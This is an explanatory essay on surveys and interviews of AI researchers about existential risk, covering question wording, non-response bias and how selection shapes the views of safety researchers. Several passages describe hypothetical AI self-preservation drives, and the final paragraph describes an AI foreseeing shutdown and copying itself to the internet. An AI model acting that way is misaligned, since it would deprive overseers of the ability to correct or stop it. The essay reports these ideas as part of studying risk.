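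### Whether the wording produced the answers

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained about how AI Impacts framed its questions, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been "biased toward an alarmist perspective". One question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which could bias the results because even those who doubt it have to say how it would turn out. But that question produced a lower share of respondents giving at least 10% than any of the three versions without the assumption.

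The survey itself may also have prompted respondents to think about extinction. Grace replies that half of them answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before AI Impacts mentioned extinction. This should reduce the effect, but anyone asked to put a number on extinction is still considering a possibility they might never have raised themselves.

The same survey shows that wording can greatly affect forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would become 50% likely, and others for its probability by fixed years. The first method put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second 34. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers whose forecasts shift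 by decades with the phrasing may not have firm probabilities of extinction either.

An experiment on the public found a far larger effect. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to estimate existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, these participants' estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

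Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny fraction of a percent. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too meant tiny fractions of a percent. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have probably seen other examples of rare events, give similar or higher estimates.

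These replies answer the objection about rounding better than the one about suggestion. People with no clear estimate may give ordinary percentages when asked for a percentage, and very small odds when the question uses lightning as a comparison. Neither format has a record of producing accurate extinction forecasts. The 5% median is therefore better evidence that researchers do not dismiss the risk than of how large they think it is. AI Impacts similarly says that the answers, even if unreliable as forecasts, disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

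### Who answered

Self-selected audiences can answer almost the same question very differently from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the general extinction question from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Slight differences in wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress, may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about existential risk are also likely to be unusually interested in it.

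AI Impacts wrote to researchers individually, but 85% of them did not take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. The response rate alone cannot show whether this is true. On the general extinction question, 47% of those who answered gave at least 10%. Depending on how the non-respondents would have answered, the share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from about 7% to about 92%.

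A moderate bias is more plausible than either extreme. Let *p* be the true share of researchers who would give at least 10%, and suppose they are *k* times as likely as others to respond. The share among respondents, *r*, is then

r = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p).

If 47% of respondents give a particular answer, and researchers who hold that view are twice as likely as others to take part, the true share is about 31%. The same bias could also affect the headline median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to take part, the true share would be about 41%, and the median for all researchers would be below 5%.

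Grace has several reasons to think the bias was much smaller. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50, which should have attracted people with no special interest in risk. Around 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. She says AI safety specialists probably did respond at a higher rate, but only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest.

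Her best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject "little" or "very little" thought had the same 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else. Since the result holds without committed campaigners, they cannot have produced it. The check does not cover researchers who delete the invitation because they regard all speculation about future AI as a waste of time. There is some evidence that such people exist, but very little. In 2024, AI Impacts offered non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

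Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Correcting for the two groups' low response rates would therefore push the results in opposite directions.

Another survey, run by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, provides a rough check on the 5% figure. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of 2,652 researchers (about 20%) from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022 took part. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. AI Impacts got 5% both before and after 2019, so the difference may come from who responded or from details of the questionnaire. The field's median is probably a few percent, but the exact number is not very reliable.

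### A question about worry

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London ran a survey that appears to contradict the AI Impacts results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues objected that AI Impacts had treated researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future and asked them to put a probability on extinction. They thought this hid the field's diversity and did not let respondents describe risk in their own terms. Their main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in a blank text box.

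Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. On a separate question, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an earlier survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

The UCL team sampled researchers with AI papers on arXiv, an archive where researchers often post work before a journal publishes it. The team invited 99,516 people, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Grace fairly criticises the low response and the lack of reported efforts to measure non-response bias, and the UCL team itself assumes some self-selection. However, if existential risk were the field's leading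 worry, even a serious bias would be unlikely to reduce the share who chose it to 3%.

Both surveys can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. A researcher expects high-level machine intelligence and thinks it has a 25% chance of an extremely good outcome, 35% of a good one, 20% of a neutral one, 15% of a bad one and 5% of an extremely bad one. She also thinks that AI-generated misinformation is already damaging elections and will almost certainly get worse. In the AI Impacts survey, she estimates a 5% chance of an outcome like extinction. In the UCL survey, she says that the benefits outweigh the risks, because she puts the chance of a good outcome at 60% and a bad one at 20%, and she names misinformation as her main worry.

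Suppose every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but worried most about something else. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would find that nobody named existential risk. We can infer almost nothing about the first result from the second, because a person's top worry depends on everything else they worry about. Researchers could even become more afraid of extinction while fewer of them named it, if their fear of unemployment grew faster.

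The AI Impacts respondents resemble this imaginary researcher. About a third combined optimism with an estimate of at least 5%, as noted above. When AI Impacts asked how much concern 11 possible harms deserved over the next 30 years, false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. So respondents to the two surveys agreed about priorities where the questions were most alike.

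The 3% figure is also low because of how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, with separate ones for existential risk (3.4%), "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together these five come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Not all of these people feared a catastrophe. One answer filed under alignment concerned high-stakes decisions made with AI whose goals might not match ours, which could apply to a bank's use of AI as well as to a catastrophe. But a researcher who wrote only "we can't control it" might not have been counted in the 3%, and nobody knows how many of the 11% who feared malicious use were thinking of engineered plagues.

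The surveys are still in some tension. Someone who really believed that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone, an expected loss of 400 million lives, might worry about that before anything else. But most people do not choose their worries by multiplying deaths by probabilities, and the extinction question has no deadline, while misinformation is a problem now. Many researchers may also answer 5% when asked for a number but rarely think about it afterwards.

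Answers about safety research fit either reading. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

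Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found the same mixture of hope and concern by a different method. They grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their patterns of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also compared the public with 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

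### Companies, universities and belief in AGI

If salaries and shares made people play down the risks, researchers in companies should be less worried about them than those in universities. The UCL results give this idea limited support. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations.

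On other questions the difference was small or reversed. Company researchers were more likely to worry about jobs (9% against 7%). Similar shares in both sectors thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks. Among industry researchers, 43% said AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train models on their work, compared with 47% of academics, although such a rule would cost the industry money. AI Impacts found a median extinction estimate of at least 5% in both industry and academia.

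These results do not show that employers change their staff's opinions. People who are already impatient with public fears may be more willing to join a company, or employees may become impatient after working on products and seeing how they fail. The UCL sample also provides little evidence about the frontier laboratories, since 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and the rest included government staff and employees of every kind of firm.

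Belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) made a larger difference than sector did. Just over half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not, while hype was the main worry for 2% and 10% respectively. Tech Brew (2025) reports that believers in AGI in the same survey were also more likely to see more benefits than risks overall and to favour fast development. Expecting powerful AI seems to make people take both its promise and its dangers more seriously.

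O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun's calm before the Munk debate rested on the same forecast, and researchers who share his reasoning could change their minds quickly if that forecast proved wrong.

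Most of the detailed evidence about the field was collected by mid-2024, and opinion may have changed since. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results would show a change of opinion only if the surveys reached similar researchers and asked similar questions. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, and someone might welcome slower progress without wanting anyone to stop the leading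 companies.

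## Surveys that compare safety researchers, academics and engineers

Some smaller surveys used the same questions for several groups, or covered only safety researchers. They show much bigger differences between groups than AI Impacts and the UCL team found between companies and universities. It is harder to tell whether safety researchers learned something that worried them or chose the work because they were already worried.

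### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

AI researchers already disagreed about the danger by 1973, when the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention Michie's poll and compare four groups they surveyed in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

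| Group | Replies | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the last two "technical", but they also report that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences, one of the "theoretical" groups, did technical work. This group gave the highest estimate of all, so the labels misleadingly make the result look like a disagreement between theorists and builders. Unlike the most-cited authors, its members had chosen to attend a conference about AGI, and they also expected more from the technology. Their median estimate of the chance that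 machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors.

The average across all respondents was 18%, but 115 of the 170 replies came from the conference groups. The Greek association and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%. When the overall figure is quoted as the opinion of AI experts, it mostly reflects the views of people who went to events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

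Some sceptics also refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who had given a keynote at the theory conference, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, too few to show whether the others shared Dreyfus's opinion.

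### Disagreement among safety researchers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. In one, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. This outcome is broader than extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts.

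Respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80%, and those from OpenAI about 21%. The groups were tiny, with only five people naming MIRI as their employer. Still, everyone who received the survey studied long-term AI risk for a living, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points. MIRI may have hired people who already shared its pessimism, or its staff may have convinced one another after joining.

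Bensinger, who worked in the field, had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a similar loss because technical safety problems went unsolved. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did, so he had overestimated how worried his colleagues were.

Another survey from the same period reached 75 researchers, and only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. The survey's list of answers had many more options below 10% than above 90%, which may have lowered the estimates. The choice of organisations probably affected them too.

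The most recent figures come from February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in the field, surveyed people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest estimate matched the wider field's median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, even though that survey set no deadline.

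One critic objected that the organisers had selected partly for people who shared a set of ideas, recommended memos promoting some of those ideas, and then polled the group. An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured a particular outlook, but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much. If the invitations were selective, the survey shows what one network of influential people believes, not what an AI researcher would come to believe after studying the risk.

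### Three professions under one questionnaire

Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for seven of them, with the wording slightly shortened:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
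|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
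| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because every average for this group is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). The same reasoning suggests that about 55 academics and 14 people from industry rated them.

The seven safety researchers and 55 academics differed by 1.7 points on the first statement, which is unlikely to be luck even with groups this small. If opinions within each group varied as much as in the whole sample, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.5 points. Academics and industry differed by 0.3 points, and chance would typically produce about 0.4, so the survey provides no real evidence that engineers in companies are calmer than academics.

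The backgrounds of the seven safety researchers matter more than chance variation in the sample. Most had taken part in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, the programme in which Field carried out the survey. Such a fellowship attracts people who already want to work on AI risk. Seven people from OpenAI's safety staff might have answered quite differently, judging by the gap between employers in 2021.

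The three groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is one of the main premises of the argument for danger. They differed much more on whether people could simply switch such systems off. A researcher who expects AIs to develop this drive but believes people could still switch them off has little reason to fear a catastrophe.

Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. They may think public warnings go too far and still want their colleagues to take the problem seriously.

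### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field also looked at which beliefs went together and described two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" expect future systems to have no goals of their own, believe people can switch them off, think the risks are overstated and want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge and want more caution. Respondents who thought nobody should ever build AGI rated the statement about turning AIs off 1.8 on average, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon.

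This resembles the division between LeCun, who compares AI to turbojets, and Tegmark, who compares humans to lost species, and it suggests that the division extends beyond a few famous debaters. However, part of the pattern comes from the survey's wording, because anyone who says that AIs will have no drives of their own can hardly agree that drives for self-preservation will emerge.

Most of the links may also be weak. Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many researchers could still hold mixed views. The same correlations could appear if researchers were spread evenly along a scale from "tool" to "agent", with most of them in the middle.

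### Whether unfamiliarity explains the calm

Field thinks scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. One test concerned "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Before the Munk debate, Bengio used this idea to argue that an AI has a reason to keep itself running whatever its goal.

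Field writes in the paper's summary that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure covers only those who said they knew a fair amount about it or knew it well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and the true share also includes those in the 63% who had only heard of it.

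Not knowing a technical term is also common within machine learning. In the same survey, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields or had only heard of them, although this type of statistical model appears in the field's textbooks. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well.

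People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The differences on some other questions look larger. For example, 15% of respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) at least fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

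The safety researchers themselves could produce some of that difference. About 26 of the 111 respondents counted as familiar with scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or four people, agreed that we can always turn AI off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average rating was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, the share who agreed among the other 19 would be 21%. That is still well below 41%, but it depends on four people's answers.

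Even a solid correlation would not show that people are less worried because they know less. As with the AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about AI risk, people may have read the papers because they were already worried, and someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read them.

An experiment can separate these possibilities, and Field included a small one. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three argued that advanced technology is dangerous, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. When respondents rated the statements again, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that the passages had any effect. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews resist persuasion. However, only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could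 have missed a moderate effect. It also tested the effect of less than five minutes of reading, which is very different from knowing a body of research.

Longer exposure to the arguments changed more minds. At the Harvard event described in the previous section, 89 people estimated the risk before and after hearing MIRI's president, Nate Soares, explain why superintelligence could kill everyone and respond to counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called their knowledge expert-level, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. New information or a persuasive speaker can evidently change newcomers' views, at least immediately afterward. Soares co-wrote the study, and some attendees may have felt pressure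 to agree with him.

Before he spoke, though, people who had read a great deal about AI risk were no more worried than those who had read little. This seems to contradict Field, but the two samples could distort the link between knowledge and worry in opposite directions. People who know little about AI risk and don't care about it rarely attend an evening talk on it, so the Harvard audience members who were new to the subject were unusually worried for newcomers. Field added a group from a safety fellowship, whose members were both knowledgeable and worried, which strengthens the link.

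Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and reported in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments for danger. The link was weak but fairly consistent. These results suggest that unfamiliarity may explain a little of AI researchers' lack of concern, but it cannot explain why safety researchers who know the same literature give risk estimates that range from a few percent to more than 90%.

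### How selection can create a gap by itself

Consider 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 500 are very worried about catastrophe. Suppose that 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into safety work. The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on anyone learning anything:

- Very worried researchers who enter safety work: 500 × 20% = 100
- Other researchers who enter safety work: 9,500 × 1% = 95
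- Share of the safety group who are very worried: 100 ÷ 195 ≈ 51%

Worry is ten times as common among the safety researchers as in the original population, although nobody has changed their mind. The formula for non-response bias in the previous section gives the same result, with *p* = 5% and *k* = 20, because joining a profession and answering a survey sort people in the same way. If worried safety researchers are also twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a questionnaire, they will make up 68% of the replies.

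The same formula shows how strong selection would have to be to produce a gap seen in real surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about one researcher in ten gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. At the 2026 summit, at least half of the respondents gave at least a 25% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. If the two questions measured the same thing and opinion had not changed in between, selection alone would explain the difference as long as people with such high estimates were about nine times as likely as others to attend the summit. Selection that strong is quite plausible, because few people devote a career to preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, and the organisers wanted people who took such disasters seriously.

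Selection into safety work explains much less about why everyone else is calm, because too few people move into it to change the rest of the field much. In the example, 400 of the 9,805 researchers who stay in other work are very worried, or 4.1%, compared with 5% at the start.

The earlier decision to enter AI could matter more for the field as a whole. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to specialise in AGI. In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. AI Impacts concedes that the AGI researchers' greater knowledge might explain the gap instead. Similar sorting would occur if people who believe in AGI left universities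 for frontier laboratories.

People can expect rapid AI progress and still worry about the results. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were the group most convinced that existing methods could produce AGI. People may therefore enter safety work because they believe both that AGI is coming and that it will be hard to control. Someone who expects AGI but doesn't think it will be hard to control has good reason to build AI, while someone who doesn't expect AGI may see no urgent problem, even if they think it would be hard to control.

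Selection also does not explain why the original 500 were worried. Some may have been anxious by temperament, and others may have studied the arguments as students and found them convincing. In the second case, learning produced the opinion, and career choice only brought together the people who held it. Either way, hearing that 51% of safety researchers are very worried teaches a listener nothing more about AI than hearing that 5% of the original population were.

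### What would separate selection from learning

To find out which process produced the gap, researchers would need to record people's estimates before they choose a speciality and ask them again years later. Suppose 1,000 doctoral students give estimates on their first day, and 50 later go into safety work. If those 50 started with a median of 25%, the rest started with 5%, and neither median changed later, selection explains the difference. If both groups started at 5% and the 50 rose to 25% only after they began safety work, something about the job changed their minds.

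People who become more worried about AI risk after joining an AI company may be responding to evidence from AI systems or to the opinions of their new colleagues. A study could try to distinguish the two by comparing staff who test models with staff in the same office who handle events or accounts. If both groups became equally worried, their colleagues' opinions would be the more likely cause, though colleagues also tell one another about evidence. The study would also have to keep surveying people after they leave.

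No study of this kind appears to have been published. The closest is a Forecasting Research Institute panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. In the panel's eighth wave, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the ninth, in May and June 2026, it asked about global catastrophes, as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports. If the institute repeats the catastrophe questions in later waves too, the answers could show whether the same people become more or less worried as AI advances. But the institute doesn't separate safety researchers from engineers in its results for experts. It also recruited people who were already experts, so any selection into the field had taken place before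 the first question.

AI researchers seem willing to answer more than once. When Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees again five or six months later, 82 replied.

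## Interviews with researchers in laboratories and universities

A survey respondent can give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction without explaining why, but an interviewer can ask for reasons. Severin Field, who ran the questionnaire for safety researchers, academics and engineers described in the previous section, later conducted such interviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three at other technology companies and two at non-profits.

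The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. If such systems led to recursive self-improvement, they could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves faster and faster without human help. Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify other dangers, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six worried that the first company or country to automate AI research could use its lead to stay ahead of everyone else.

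We can't conclude that four-fifths of AI researchers think this way, because Field and the interviewees had spent much of an hour discussing automated research before comparing it with other risks. When the team at University College London asked researchers for their main worry without suggesting one, only 3% named existential risk.

### A clear path or major obstacles

Most of the laboratory researchers thought that steady improvements to existing methods would lead to automated AI research. The academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that would require new ideas. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer, across all the groups, expected scaling to be enough.

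The sceptics mainly doubted that AI could be original. One PhD student argued that language models could not produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. A developer can train a model to program by checking whether its code runs, but there is no comparable check for whether a hypothesis is promising. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) had made the same distinction a year earlier.

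The ability to judge research ideas is a crux for at least some of the interviewees. Two participants thought models could already produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to pick out the good ones. A laboratory researcher, who also considered this ability decisive, said that models had until recently been unable to rank their own answers, and that once models could evaluate their own work well enough, human time would no longer limit progress. A researcher at another large technology company said that better scores on a test of judging ideas in unfamiliar areas would make an intelligence explosion seem closer.

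Progress since the interviews has been closer to what the laboratory researchers expected. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), AI led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

The two groups disagreed more about whether automated research was coming than about whether it would be dangerous. Twenty of the 25 interviewees, including at least four of the nine academics, named it among the worst risks. Those who were less concerned often gave the same technical obstacles as their reason, and only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Some individuals differed from their group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a laboratory researcher criticised the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement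 and expected gradual change.

### How the researchers explained the split

Participants gave reasons that match all four explanations for disagreement about AI risk. A former laboratory researcher gave a proximity explanation, saying that people inside the companies had seen first-hand how fast AI was improving, and that they remembered objections from two and four years earlier and had watched them turn out to be false. A current laboratory researcher found academics less well informed about the subject than many politicians.

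Laboratory participants also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" in the technology often leave universities for the companies. Field adds that the companies attract them with enormous salaries, large research budgets and a chance to influence how AI develops.

Like Conitzer, the academics traced their scepticism to the field's broken promises, and they judged the new claims by that record. The former laboratory researcher also appealed to history, but to the part that laboratory staff remember, in which predictions of failure proved wrong. Both records are largely public, so a person could learn either one without working in a laboratory or a university.

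The more sceptical participants said that laboratories depend on investors, who reward bold claims. In universities, peer reviewers reward criticism. A professor described the attitude there as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a PhD student said that colleagues might treat anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. Laboratory staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of the idea.

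Pressure from investors explains the laboratories' confidence better than it explains their fear. A company that seems close to automating research may find it easier to raise money, but its staff have no obvious financial reason to call such automation one of the worst risks from AI. Michael I. Jordan would answer that talk of doom also attracts attention. But the participants spoke anonymously, so they had little to gain personally from making a dramatic claim.

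### Why these explanations are weak evidence

A researcher may know they became more worried after joining a laboratory, but they can't tell what they would have thought if they had stayed at a university. Suppose someone changed jobs in 2022 and by 2025 expected AI to automate research. ChatGPT and its successors came out during those three years, and the researcher's former colleagues saw them too.

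People may also tend to attribute their own beliefs to evidence and their opponents' beliefs to culture or money. Laboratory staff talked about what they had seen, while sceptics brought up the investors. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work described academic scepticism as cultural. These pressures may be real, but each side would probably have mentioned them even if they had not caused the disagreement.

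Former laboratory staff could provide a better test, because they have the experience but no longer receive the salary. They should still hold the laboratories' view if first-hand experience explains it, but some should change their minds after leaving if pay or office culture explains it. The four former staff in the study had mixed views, which fits either explanation, and some people may leave a laboratory because they already disagree with it.

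Participants who knew the Chinese AI research community said scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there, and a professor in China described the country's AI companies as more interested in applications and profit. Several European participants reported similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom. If these second-hand accounts are right, building AI is not enough to make people expect an intelligence explosion, and the culture of Silicon Valley may account for part of the disagreement.

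The proximity explanation could still become stronger if companies stop sharing their best systems. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to reserve models that could do AI research for internal use, and only four expected companies to release them publicly. If the ten are right, laboratory staff will see evidence that academics cannot, which would make their testimony more valuable but harder for outsiders to check.

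### Who took part and who sorted the answers

Field invited 182 people to get the 25 interviews. Seven participants had written papers that came up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight had links to relevant conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including people Field knew from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field looked for people with contrarian views, but few participants are likely to have been new to the subject. If many of the laboratory staff came through the safety programme and many of the academics through the paper searches, recruitment alone could have produced much of the split between the two groups.

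The small number of interviews adds to the uncertainty. Suppose six of the seven laboratory researchers and three of the nine academics saw a clear path. If people's views had nothing to do with where they worked, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in 18.

Field alone developed the categories for the themes in the transcripts, and no one else checked how consistently they fitted. For the charts comparing the groups, Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified the participants' positions and could answer "unsure". Field and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random and make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. The laboratory researchers' expectations are not limited to this small sample, however, since 1,224 employees of frontier companies later signed a statement that their companies might be close to automating AI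 research.

### Objections from before ChatGPT

Vael Gates's 97 interviews from early 2022 show how researchers answered arguments about AI risk before ChatGPT existed. Gates emailed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML and offered to pay them for an interview. The invitation asked about AI's benefits and risks without mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% responded, so the sample favoured friendly, sociable people with time to talk.

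Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive. Of those who said it never would, some could not see current progress leading to it. Others thought that machines would lack human creativity, or that AGI would require a body or a full scientific understanding of the brain. In a talk about the interviews, Gates described replying that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution.

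Gates then put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Some researchers replied that normal progress would solve the problem, that developers would test systems before using them, or that alignment did not have to be perfect. Others pointed out that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another. The second argument was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Common objections were that nobody would design a system with that incentive, that people could physically stop it, and that humans or other AIs would supervise it. Gates countered that a system as intelligent as a person might foresee the attempt to stop it and copy itself to the internet first.

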